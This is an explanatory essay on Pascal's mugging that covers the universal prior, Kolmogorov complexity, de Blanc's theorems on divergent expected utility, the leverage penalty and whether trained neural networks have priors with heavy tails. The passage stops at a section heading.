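# Do trained neural networks have priors like the one behind Pascal's mugging?

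## Pascal's mugging, the universal prior and what counts as a network's prior

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum and, without evidence, makes a promise or threat so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to outweigh the sum. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds, but the mugging involves only finite numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described it in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) as a problem for a machine that considers every possibility and ranks them by simplicity.

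A prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. The machine Yudkowsky imagined would start from something like the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes that prior into them. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and train the network by changing them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Even so, researchers have found that networks tend towards simple answers, so they might share the weakness Yudkowsky saw in his machine.

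### The mugger's offer

In Yudkowsky's story, a man asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too big for ordinary exponents. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall, each the exponent of the one below. The known universe does not hold enough atoms to write that number out in digits, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

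Yudkowsky granted that the threat is far less probable than its short English description suggests, since it requires our world to be a simulation and the man to be in touch with someone outside it. But he argued that 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large for this to matter. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give 3↑↑↑↑3 for practical purposes, so an agent that acts on the product would pay the man.

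Critics of Pascal's wager often reply that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, so the infinite stakes cancel. The mugger's stakes are finite, so they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines the decision. One reader objected in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* that refusing might save people as easily as kill them. Another answered that people do what they say somewhat more often than chance would predict, which is enough of an imbalance for the mugger's argument to work. Yudkowsky himself would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

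The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay its contents many times over. Pascal at first argues that bigger promises deserve less belief. He allows perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would bring back ten times the money, and a much lower chance that he would bring back 2,000 times. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how probable it is that he would keep any promise at all, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, or 1 Util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 Utils in return for 1, and he hands over the wallet. Pascal abandoned his earlier defence when he gave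 a single probability for every promise, whatever its size.

### What the mugging needs

Both versions rely on expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates expected utility maximization with a choice between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $100. If utility is just money, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 against 10, so the rational agent gambles. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this policy on the grounds that it does best over arbitrarily many tries. That defense is weak in Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, where the chance of a payout is one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal would have to accept such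 an offer every second for some 300 million years before he could expect a single payout.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the agent's credence (its degree of belief) in the mugger's claim never reaches zero, its utility is unbounded, and it chooses by multiplying the two. The argument fails if any one of them is false. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. If his utility stopped at a trillion Utils, the best conceivable offer would be worth a ten-thousandth of a Util to him, and he would keep his wallet.

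An agent that sets the credence to zero can never raise it, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero. An agent that starts by giving zero probability to "all ravens are black" will still give it zero after seeing a million black ravens and no others. Any hypothesis that might be true therefore needs a prior above zero, however small.

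An agent with a credence above zero is vulnerable only if that credence falls slowly enough as the claimed payoff N grows. If the credence is proportional to N⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail exponent, the expected payoff is proportional to N × N⁻ᵃ, or N¹⁻ᵃ.

| Tail exponent a | Credence in a payoff of N, in proportion to | Expected payoff as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the same for every N) | grows like N |
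| ½ | 1/√N | grows like √N |
| 1 | 1/N | stays level |
| 2 | 1/N² | shrinks like 1/N |

Bostrom's Pascal belongs in the top row. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* described the case in the next row, remarking that a probability of one in the square root of 3↑↑↑3 would still leave an unimaginably large threat. The leverage penalty, a rule that lowers the prior of being able to affect N people in proportion to 1/N, is meant to give an exponent of about 1. If the exponent is below 1, a mugger who is refused can always succeed by naming a bigger number.

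### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Finding the tail of the universal prior requires an exact measure of simplicity. A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, and its programs can be written as strings of bits (0s and 1s). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on that computer.

A program that amounts to "print 7 a million times" can produce a file of a million 7s, and in a compact language it might take 200 bits. A file that records a million rolls of a ten-sided die usually needs a much longer program. No rule generates the rolls, so the program has to contain the digits themselves, at about 3.3 bits each, or about 3.3 million bits in total. The rolls could by luck have a hidden pattern, but there are too few short programs for this to happen often. Fewer than one in a thousand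 of the possible files has a program more than ten bits shorter than the list of its digits.

The universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each computable hypothesis a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus its program length. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the formal construction, which amounts to feeding coin tosses to a universal computer. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. The tosses produce a particular 200-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the file of 7s has a prior probability of at least that. The prior probability of the die rolls is something like 2 to the power of minus 3.3 million.

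Rathmanner and Hutter connect the universal prior with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the data, and Occam's razor favours the simpler ones. The universal prior follows Epicurus in giving no computable hypothesis a probability of zero, which is the first ingredient of the mugging. The problem comes from its preference for simplicity. Most large numbers have no pattern, so specifying such a number N takes about as many bits as N has binary digits. This puts its prior near 1/N and keeps the expected payoff about level. But a few lines of code can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, just as they can produce the file of 7s. Adding a fifth arrow takes only a few more bits, so it reduces the prior by a modest factor while making the number vastly larger. Along a series of payoffs like these, credence falls more slowly than any tail exponent above zero would allow. Peter de Blanc formalised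 this point in theorems.

No network could have this prior exactly, because no program can compute it. Sterkenburg gives a proof of the general case, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

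The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching machines changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, but this constant can be arbitrarily large, and the ratio between the two resulting probabilities for any single sequence can be anything. Sterkenburg concludes that every actual prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of machine and computing limits. Calling a network "approximately Solomonoff" therefore doesn't show whether its prior leads to the mugging. To find out, one has to specify which of the network's probabilities are meant and then examine how they fall as payoffs rise.

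### Four things called a prior

Researchers use the word "prior" for at least four properties of a network.

The prior over functions is a property of the untrained network. A function here is the complete table of outputs that a network gives for a set of inputs, and its prior is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce that table. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this prior on a small network by drawing the weights 100 million times and counting how often each function came up.

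Training may also add a bias. Engineers mostly train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on some of the examples, and this could favour functions that random weights do not. To measure this effect, researchers train many copies of a network from different random starting weights and compare the functions the copies learn with those that the prior over functions predicts. In the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report that the prediction is accurate for small classification tasks. In their preprint, they do not rule out useful biases from gradient descent itself.

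A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, also has a string probability for every sequence of words. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the text.

The last of these is credence, the probability a model assigns to a claim being true. One can ask a language model to state its credence, or infer it from which bets the model accepts.

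These four quantities describe different objects, so a result about one may not hold for another. For example, a network that takes in a promise and outputs a credence might return one in a billion for every magical promise, whatever its size, or it might return 1/N² for a promise of size N. Both functions have very short descriptions, so a bias towards simple functions hardly favours either. But the constant function has a tail exponent of 0, which leaves the network open to the mugger, while 1/N² has an exponent of 2, which protects it. Even very strong evidence of simplicity bias in the prior over functions therefore doesn't determine the tail of the credences.

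"Simple" can also mean different things. Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Mingard and colleagues used a measure from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression methods, which are related to those used in zip files. The measure detects repetition, so it rates the file of 7s as simple but not the digits of pi, which don't repeat even though a short program generates them. Sterkenburg, discussing this work, finds the match with a popular compression method interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat the network's prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's. Findings about small networks also can't be assumed to hold for large ones, since Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

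The mugger's threat is the clearest example of the difference between string probability and credence. A model trained on many pages that quote Yudkowsky's post may give the threat a high string probability because each word is predictable from the words before it, but this doesn't indicate that the model rates the threat as likely to be true. A long true sentence can also have a lower string probability than a short false one, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number no greater than one.

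Even a model's stated credence may not match its behaviour. A model could report a one-in-a-billion chance that an offer will pay out, yet decline it when the payoff is a trillion times its stake. The refusal alone would not show why. The model's credence might be lower than it reported, its utility might be bounded, or it might not choose by multiplying probability by utility.

For neural networks, the question has two parts. The first is whether the probability of a claim falls more slowly than its payoff rises (a tail exponent below 1) under the prior over functions, the bias from training, the string probability or the credence. The second is whether any part of the network, or of the system that uses it, multiplies that probability by the payoff to make choices.

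## Proofs that payoffs outrun probabilities under the universal prior

Suppose that the mugger's story about magic powers takes 1,000 bits to specify, and that he promises 10¹⁰⁰⁰ happy days. The number 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has a short description, so naming it might take only 20 more bits. The universal prior of the whole claim is then about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁷, and the expected payoff is

10⁻³⁰⁷ × 10¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁹³ happy days.

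These bit counts are invented, but the outcome hardly depends on them. The story and the number together would have to take about 3,322 bits to bring the expected payoff down to a single day. Even then, the mugger could promise 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) days instead. This might take another ten bits to describe, which lowers the prior by a factor of about 1,000, but it would now take more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ bits to bring the expected payoff down to a day.

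The table gives four promises that go with the same 1,000-bit story.

| Promised payoff | Bits to name it | Prior of the claim | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patternless number near 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,322 | 10⁻¹³⁰¹ | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 20 | 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) | 30 | 10⁻³¹⁰ | 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰ − 310) |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 40 | 10⁻³¹³ | 3↑↑↑↑3, for practical purposes |

In the first row the mugger gains nothing, because he has to list every digit.

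### Enormous numbers with short programs

Knuth's arrows describe 3↑↑↑↑3 in so few bits because each operation repeats the one before it. If ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows and a single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, two rules define all the others:

a ↑ⁿ 1 = a

a ↑ⁿ b = a ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (a ↑ⁿ (b − 1))

For example, 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑↑2). A short recursive function can apply these rules. No physical computer could finish calculating 3↑↑↑↑3 this way, but the universal prior depends on a program's length, not on its running time or memory.

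Few large numbers have such short programs, but the mugger chooses which number to name, and he needs only one.

He can also name much larger numbers than he could with arrows. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The busy beaver function, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states can run on a blank tape before it halts. *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes that BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. If a program could calculate an upper limit on BB(n), it could also determine whether any machine halts, by running the machine for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine.

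A mugger could promise an enormous payoff by offering one happy day for every step that even a small Turing machine runs. Aaronson reports in *Busy Beaver Updates* that Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for at least 10^10^...^10 steps, a tower of 15 tens. In June 2025 a contributor to the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, raised that bound and then raised it again nine days later, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The record holder on the Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(6)* page has twelve instructions with 28 possibilities for each, so specifying it takes about 58 bits, plus a fixed number for a program that simulates Turing machines.

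### De Blanc's 2007 proof

These examples rely on a particular story and a particular way of naming numbers. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a general result that doesn't depend on either of these or on a mugger.

His agent chooses a number k, which represents an action. The environment returns another number, h(k), and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and knows their outputs. Its hypotheses include every function that a program can compute for all inputs and that matches those known outputs. The expected utility of an untried action k is

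EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses f.

De Blanc made two further assumptions. The first is that the probabilities have a computable positive lower bound. Given a program's number in a list of all programs, one can calculate a positive number no larger than the probability of the function that program computes, even if the probability itself is not computable. The universal prior meets this condition because a program of L bits guarantees its hypothesis a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, and a program's length is computable. The second assumption is that utility is unbounded and that, for any chosen amount, a program can search for outcomes with at least that much utility. The theorem also covers unbounded losses, but the proof is easier to follow with gains.

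The proof begins with a function that behaves like the busy beaver. For a fixed untried action k, let B(j) be the largest output on input k from any program numbered j or lower, ignoring programs that never finish. De Blanc showed that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If it did not, some computable function F would be greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, numbered m, outputs F(m) on input k. But B(m) is at least as large as that output, which contradicts the assumption that F is greater than B everywhere.

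De Blanc then turned each program n into a hypothesis about the environment, G(n). For inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) returns the recorded outputs. For any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for an outcome with at least as much utility as the resulting number. If program n finishes, G(n) is a computable function that fits all the data, so the agent must give it some probability. When n is the program that produced B(j), the hypothesis has a utility of at least B(j).

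How small can the probabilities of these hypotheses be? Let q(j) be 1 divided by the lowest floor for any of the hypotheses G(0) to G(j), rounded up. If the lowest floor is one in a million, for instance, q(j) is a million. Because the floor is computable and the recipe for G is mechanical, q is computable too. B(j) is therefore at least as large as q(j) for infinitely many values of j. In each of these cases the agent has a hypothesis with a probability of at least 1/q(j) and a utility of at least B(j), which contributes

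p × U ≥ B(j) / q(j) ≥ 1

to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, so the expected utility of k is undefined.

Expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded, because if utility always lies between −M and M, so does its weighted average. De Blanc concluded that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

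The busy beaver function grows so fast that this result is very hard to avoid by adjusting the utilities or the prior. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of happy days, it rises extremely slowly but is still computable and unbounded, so the theorem applies. A much harsher penalty on complexity, such as a weight of 2 to the power of −2ᴸ for a program of L bits, doesn't help either, because it still sets a computable lower bound on the program's probability.

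The proof also gives terms larger than 1. Since q(j)² is computable, B(j) exceeds it infinitely often, and when it does, the payoff is larger than (1/p)². The same holds for any other power of q(j). So for every tail exponent a > 0, infinitely many hypotheses have probability at least N⁻ᵃ, where N is the payoff.

The theorem implies that paying and refusing both lack an expected utility if the agent has tried neither. It does not imply that the agent will pay. If the two actions are compared hypothesis by hypothesis, each G(n) cancels, because it gives the same outcome for every untried action. But a program can just as easily compute a hypothesis that gives the enormous payoff for paying and a fixed, ordinary outcome for refusing. The differences in utility then also outgrow the probabilities, so the comparison has no definite value.

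A comment on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* sketches a shorter argument for what its writer believes is an equivalent result. It uses the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2ⁿ Utils if the first tails comes on toss n. The chance of that prize is 2⁻ⁿ, so each value of n adds 1 to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. For any unbounded computable utility function, a program can implement such a game by drawing a target utility at random and searching for an outcome with at least that much utility. The universal prior gives this program a positive weight, and an infinite expectation multiplied by any positive weight, even 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, is still infinite. Unlike de Blanc's proof, this argument needs a hypothesis that involves chance, though one is enough.

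### From one choice to a lifetime of choices

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the theorem to an agent that keeps interacting with its environment. In each cycle the agent acts and receives a perception, which can depend on everything it has done so far. A policy is a rule that selects the next action from the history of actions and perceptions, and the agent evaluates a policy by the expected utility of following it forever.

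As before, every computable environment has a positive probability with a computable lower bound. De Blanc's example prior gives the i-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ and rescales the weights of the valid programs to sum to 1. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Since no program can read an infinite sequence, de Blanc assumed that some finite openings guarantee a minimum utility, that a program can calculate this minimum, and that for any number, some opening guarantees a utility above it.

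The proof again builds hypotheses from programs. Each constructed environment first reproduces the perceptions the agent has already had, then delivers a preset sequence worth at least as much as the program's output, whatever the agent does. Such an environment gives every past observation probability 1, so by Bayes' rule those observations cannot lower its probability. The payoffs then grow faster than the probabilities shrink, as in the 2007 proof.

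If utility is unbounded only above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded only below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies in any of these cases.

De Blanc found his assumption that utility is a function of perceptions especially doubtful. He compared an agent with such a utility function to someone who cares about seeing their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. Dropping this assumption is one of four ways he listed to avoid his result. His theorem would then no longer apply, and whether the sums converge would depend on the utility function.

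*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note posted online, describes an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of happy lives in the world. It assumes that the universe could be the output of a program, and considers a program that contains a record of all the agent's past observations and then simulates one long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. If C is the length of everything except m, including the record, then C doesn't depend on m. The program takes about C + log₂ m bits, so its prior is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. Raising m from 10 to 20 halves the prior but increases the number of lives from 10↑↑↑10 to 20↑↑↑20. The expected utility therefore diverges, even though the agent's utility doesn't depend on its perceptions. The argument requires that identical simulated lives add up in value without limit, which a defender of some other utility function could deny.

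An uncomputable utility function can also keep expected utility finite. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions. This utility is unbounded, but he stated that its expected value is finite under any policy. In his illustrative prior, environment number i has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Writing down i takes only about log₂ i bits, so under a fixed computable policy, that environment can produce perceptions with a complexity of at most log₂ i plus a constant. The weights therefore fall much faster than the utilities rise. The example depends on this steep prior. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the expected complexity is infinite because complex sequences are numerous enough to offset their small weights. An agent with that prior would need a utility function that grows still more slowly.

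De Blanc also suggested using a smaller hypothesis space that leaves out some computable environments. But he thought bounded utility might be the simplest solution, since it guarantees that expected utility converges without changing the prior.

A condition in recent work on universal agents has the same effect. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to goals other than reward. The generalised agent weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and its utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the utility to any desired precision. This condition ensures that a best policy exists. It also implies that utility is bounded, because the set of possible histories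 is compact and a continuous function on a compact set is always bounded.

A bound on reward does not by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. The reward never exceeds 1, but the agent always does better by waiting one more step, and if it waits forever it gets nothing.

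### A counterexample that left out hypotheses

The post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, set out to find an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. Its author made a list of hypotheses and gave the i-th one a probability of 3/4ⁱ, so that the probabilities added up to 1. The outcome under the i-th hypothesis was never greater than 2ⁱ, and utility was equal to the outcome. The expected utility was therefore at most

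3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + ... = 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + ... = 3.

The arithmetic is correct, but commenters objected that de Blanc's theorem requires the list to include every computable function that agrees with the observations. One of them identified a missing function, which matches the fourth hypothesis on all the inputs tried so far and returns −k for any other input k. Both functions fit the data equally well, so an agent that considers one must also consider the other. The author accepted that this probably refuted the counterexample.

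More data would not usefully shrink the list of permitted hypotheses. As another commenter pointed out, any computable function becomes a permitted hypothesis if its values on the tried inputs are replaced with the observed ones. The counterexample works only if the agent gives zero probability to ideas that nothing has ruled out, such as that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Many people would gladly give that idea zero probability, but the universal prior does not.

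Another suggestion in the same discussion comes closer to evading the theorem. It gives hypothesis number n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ divided by its payoff, so that the hypothesis adds no more than 2⁻ⁿ to the expected utility. The author objected that these weights might not add up to 1, but rescaling would fix that. The real obstacle, as a commenter explained, is that calculating the weight requires running program n to find its payoff, and the program may never halt. The weights are still mathematically well defined. Every computable function gets a positive weight, and the expected utility of the action in question is finite. The theorem does not apply to these weights because they have no computable positive lower bound.

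For this reason, one participant thought de Blanc's result was easy to oversell. He saw the divergence as an artifact of having to put a number on every program before knowing whether it computes anything meaningful. This is a fair criticism of the claim that unbounded utility can never work. But an agent with the universal prior still faces the divergence, because that prior weights programs by length, which gives their probabilities the lower bound that the proof requires.

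### What the proof requires of a learner

A learner can strongly favour simple hypotheses without having such a floor. Suppose a learner gives weight 2⁻ᴸ to each hypothesis whose program is L bits long, up to 500 bits, and zero to all the rest. It prefers simplicity at least as much as the universal prior does, but it has only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected utilities are finite whenever the payoffs are. It also gives zero probability to the mugger's 1,000-bit story. De Blanc's proof requires simple functions to get probabilities above a computable minimum, and evidence that a learner gives low probabilities to complex functions cannot establish this. The theoretical bound that researchers have found for neural networks is an upper bound, so it does not establish the required minimum.

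The proof also requires the hypotheses to include every computable function. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 16 million settings, so it can compute only finitely many functions. If each function represents a hypothesis with a finite payoff, the expected utility is a finite sum. De Blanc's theorems therefore do not apply to a prior over the functions that a network of fixed size and precision can compute.

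This does not make such a network safe from Pascal's mugging. One commenter on the proposed counterexample gave the rule of thumb that whatever blows up in an infinite limit may also blow up at a point one can reach in practice. The mugger first offered 10¹⁰⁰⁰ happy days. If an agent had only two hypotheses and gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷ to the one in which the mugger keeps his promise, the offer's expected payoff would be finite, at 10⁶⁹³ happy days. The agent would still accept if it multiplied probability by utility.

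## Which changes to the prior stop the divergence

A bounded utility function removes the divergence under any prior. The alternative is to keep utility unbounded and lower the credence in large payoffs until the sums converge.

### One offer and the sum of all offers

If the tail exponent is 1 or more, the mugger can't win by naming a bigger number, because the expected value of a single offer no longer grows with N. But expected utility sums over every possible outcome of an action, and that sum can be infinite even when each term is small. Whether it is finite depends on how closely the possible payoffs are spaced.

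| Tail exponent a | One offer, as N grows | Sum over payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | Sum over payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | grows | infinite | credences cannot add up to 1 |
| 1 | stays constant | infinite | credences cannot add up to 1 |
| 1½ | shrinks | finite | infinite |
| 3 | shrinks | finite | finite |

If the probability of a payoff N is proportional to 1/N (an exponent of 1) and the possible payoffs double, each payoff adds the same amount to the expected value, as in the St Petersburg game. Raising the exponent to 1½ makes a bigger offer worth less than a smaller one, but the expected value is still infinite if every whole number is a possible payoff, because the terms shrink only like 1/√N.

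The philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continued Bostrom's dialogue to make this point. Their Pascal gives larger promises lower probabilities. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so any single promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. He doesn't know which number the mugger will name, so he gives each x a chance of 1/2ˣ. His expected gain, summed over every x, is then a few billionths of a day, and he keeps his wallet.

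The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he would promise x days, he says, 2ˣ other people are silently promising Pascal the same. The factor of 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, and the sum becomes

Σ x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Each term is still below a millionth, but they approach a millionth instead of zero, so the sum is infinite. This is true even though Pascal gives the story about the Boss a chance of one in 1,000 quadrillion.

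Pascal can escape the mugging by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula for the mugger's reliability. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, since Pascal accepted the old formula until it gave an answer he disliked. A steeper prior needs a justification beyond defeating the mugger.

Assigning a value to the infinite sum doesn't help either. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones such as ω, and values a probability p of playing the St Petersburg game at p × log₂(ω). An agent can rank infinite gambles by these values. But p × log₂(ω) exceeds every finite number if p is an ordinary number above zero, so the agent would still hand over its wallet for a tiny chance to play.

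### The leverage penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson gave an independent reason for an exponent of about 1. When N is large, hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of N other people. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He supposed that at most 10 people can each be solely responsible for an event, and that at most 10 events can each decide a person's fate. A randomly chosen agent then has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fate of N people. Multiplying by N gives an expected 100 lives at most, however large N is.

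This reasoning relies on counting people, so it doesn't directly cover Bostrom's version, in which Pascal himself receives all the happy days. One could count days of experience instead. A day on which someone decides what N later days will be like must be about as rare among days as Hanson's decision-maker is among people.

The main objection is that no evidence could overcome such a penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). The listener puts the chance at one in a googolplex. The mugger tears open the sky to reveal a control panel, but the listener still refuses, because he would need roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than human senses can take in. Later, a colleague shows him simple equations that fit every telescope observation. They imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people, so he has to reject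 the equations too.

For stakes the size of the visible universe, the penalty is much less severe. Yudkowsky put humanity's possible future at roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the prior probability that the hundred billion humans so far would be responsible for it at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and he estimated that the eyes deliver a megabit every second. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the penalty would put humanity's initial chance of affecting global warming at one in hundreds of billions or trillions, given how many future people the climate will affect. The same arithmetic weakens this objection, because overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits.

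Yudkowsky considered a listener who updates on the torn sky when the mugger's numbers are much larger. If the sight is a billion times more probable when the mugger is honest, the listener's credence rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. The offer is then worth a billion expected lives, so the listener should pay. Its value depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky thought this more sensible than ignoring the sky, but he was uneasy about someone handing over five dollars while practically certain that it would achieve nothing. He would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong, though he conceded that he had not fully specified a rule for doing so.

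The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts the rigidity more readily. It defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, on the grounds that refusing him is obviously not irrational. Its author admits that an agent whose credences decay this way might still take some long-shot gambles.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises another worry, that the penalty works only if moral worth requires agency. A hypothesis could describe a world with one decision-maker and N beings that feel but never decide anything. An agent picked at random from that world is certain to be the one with all the influence, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to lower the credence. Yudkowsky's version can handle this case because he suggested counting every node in a causal network instead of only agents. But the count still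 has to be finite. Gwern points out in his essay that in an infinite universe, everybody could be in a position to affect N people.

Even where it works, the penalty only caps the value of each offer. Yudkowsky noted that a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on, would still add up to infinity. He therefore combined it with the usual penalty for complexity. A hypothesis with a program of L bits and N lives at stake then gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ/N, and it contributes

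(2⁻ᴸ / N) × N = 2⁻ᴸ

to the expected total. The universal prior's construction by coin tosses ensures that these contributions add up to no more than 1, so the expected number of lives is finite.

### Credence in proportion to the offer

Gwern's essay derives an exponent of 1 from the ways a mugger could exploit any other. If credence falls more slowly than the payoff rises, the mugger raises the offer until the agent accepts. If it falls faster, the mugger splits the offer into smaller ones. Suppose an agent gives a promise of N days a credence of 1/(100 × N²), and the mugger wants 1,000 days' worth of money for a promise of a million days. The expected return is a hundred-millionth of a day, so the agent refuses. But the mugger can instead make a million separate promises of one day each, and ask a thousandth of a day's worth of money for each. The agent gives each promise a credence of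 1/100 and accepts them all, paying the same 1,000 days' worth of money for an expected 10,000 days.

The essay claims that a credence proportional to 1/N avoids both traps, but this is true only if the credence also depends on what the mugger asks for. If the credence equals c × stake/payoff, where c doesn't depend on the offer, the expected return is always c times the stake, however the mugger divides it. The agent accepts whenever c is above 1 and lowers c after each broken promise, so its losses are finite. But under this formula, a mugger who asks for $20 is 2,000 times as credible as one who asks for a penny and promises the same reward, which is hard to justify.

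If the credence is c/N and ignores the stake, splitting works after all. Every offer has the same expected value, c, so 2,000 small offers are worth 2,000 times as much as a single large one. Yudkowsky gave an example in which someone assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to a mugger's saving 3↑↑↑3 people for $5. The expected benefit is one life, so the person haggles. The mugger agrees to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and the expected benefit is still one life.

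Both splitting arguments treat each promise separately. An agent that thinks the mugger will keep either all his promises or none should assess the series as one large payoff delivered in instalments. The arguments therefore count against calculating credence from the size of each promise, but they do not show that a prior over total payoffs must have an exponent of 1.

Gwern's essay also tries to derive the linear prior from Kolmogorov complexity. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in ordinary mathematical notation, but other languages could give it a very long one. The essay suggests that, averaged over all languages, its description would be 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols long. But there are infinitely many possible languages, and the essay doesn't say how to weight them. A description that long also wouldn't give a linear prior, because a description N bits long gives a prior of 2⁻ᴺ, which falls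 far faster than 1/N and is the kind of prior the essay rejects.

### Charging for running time

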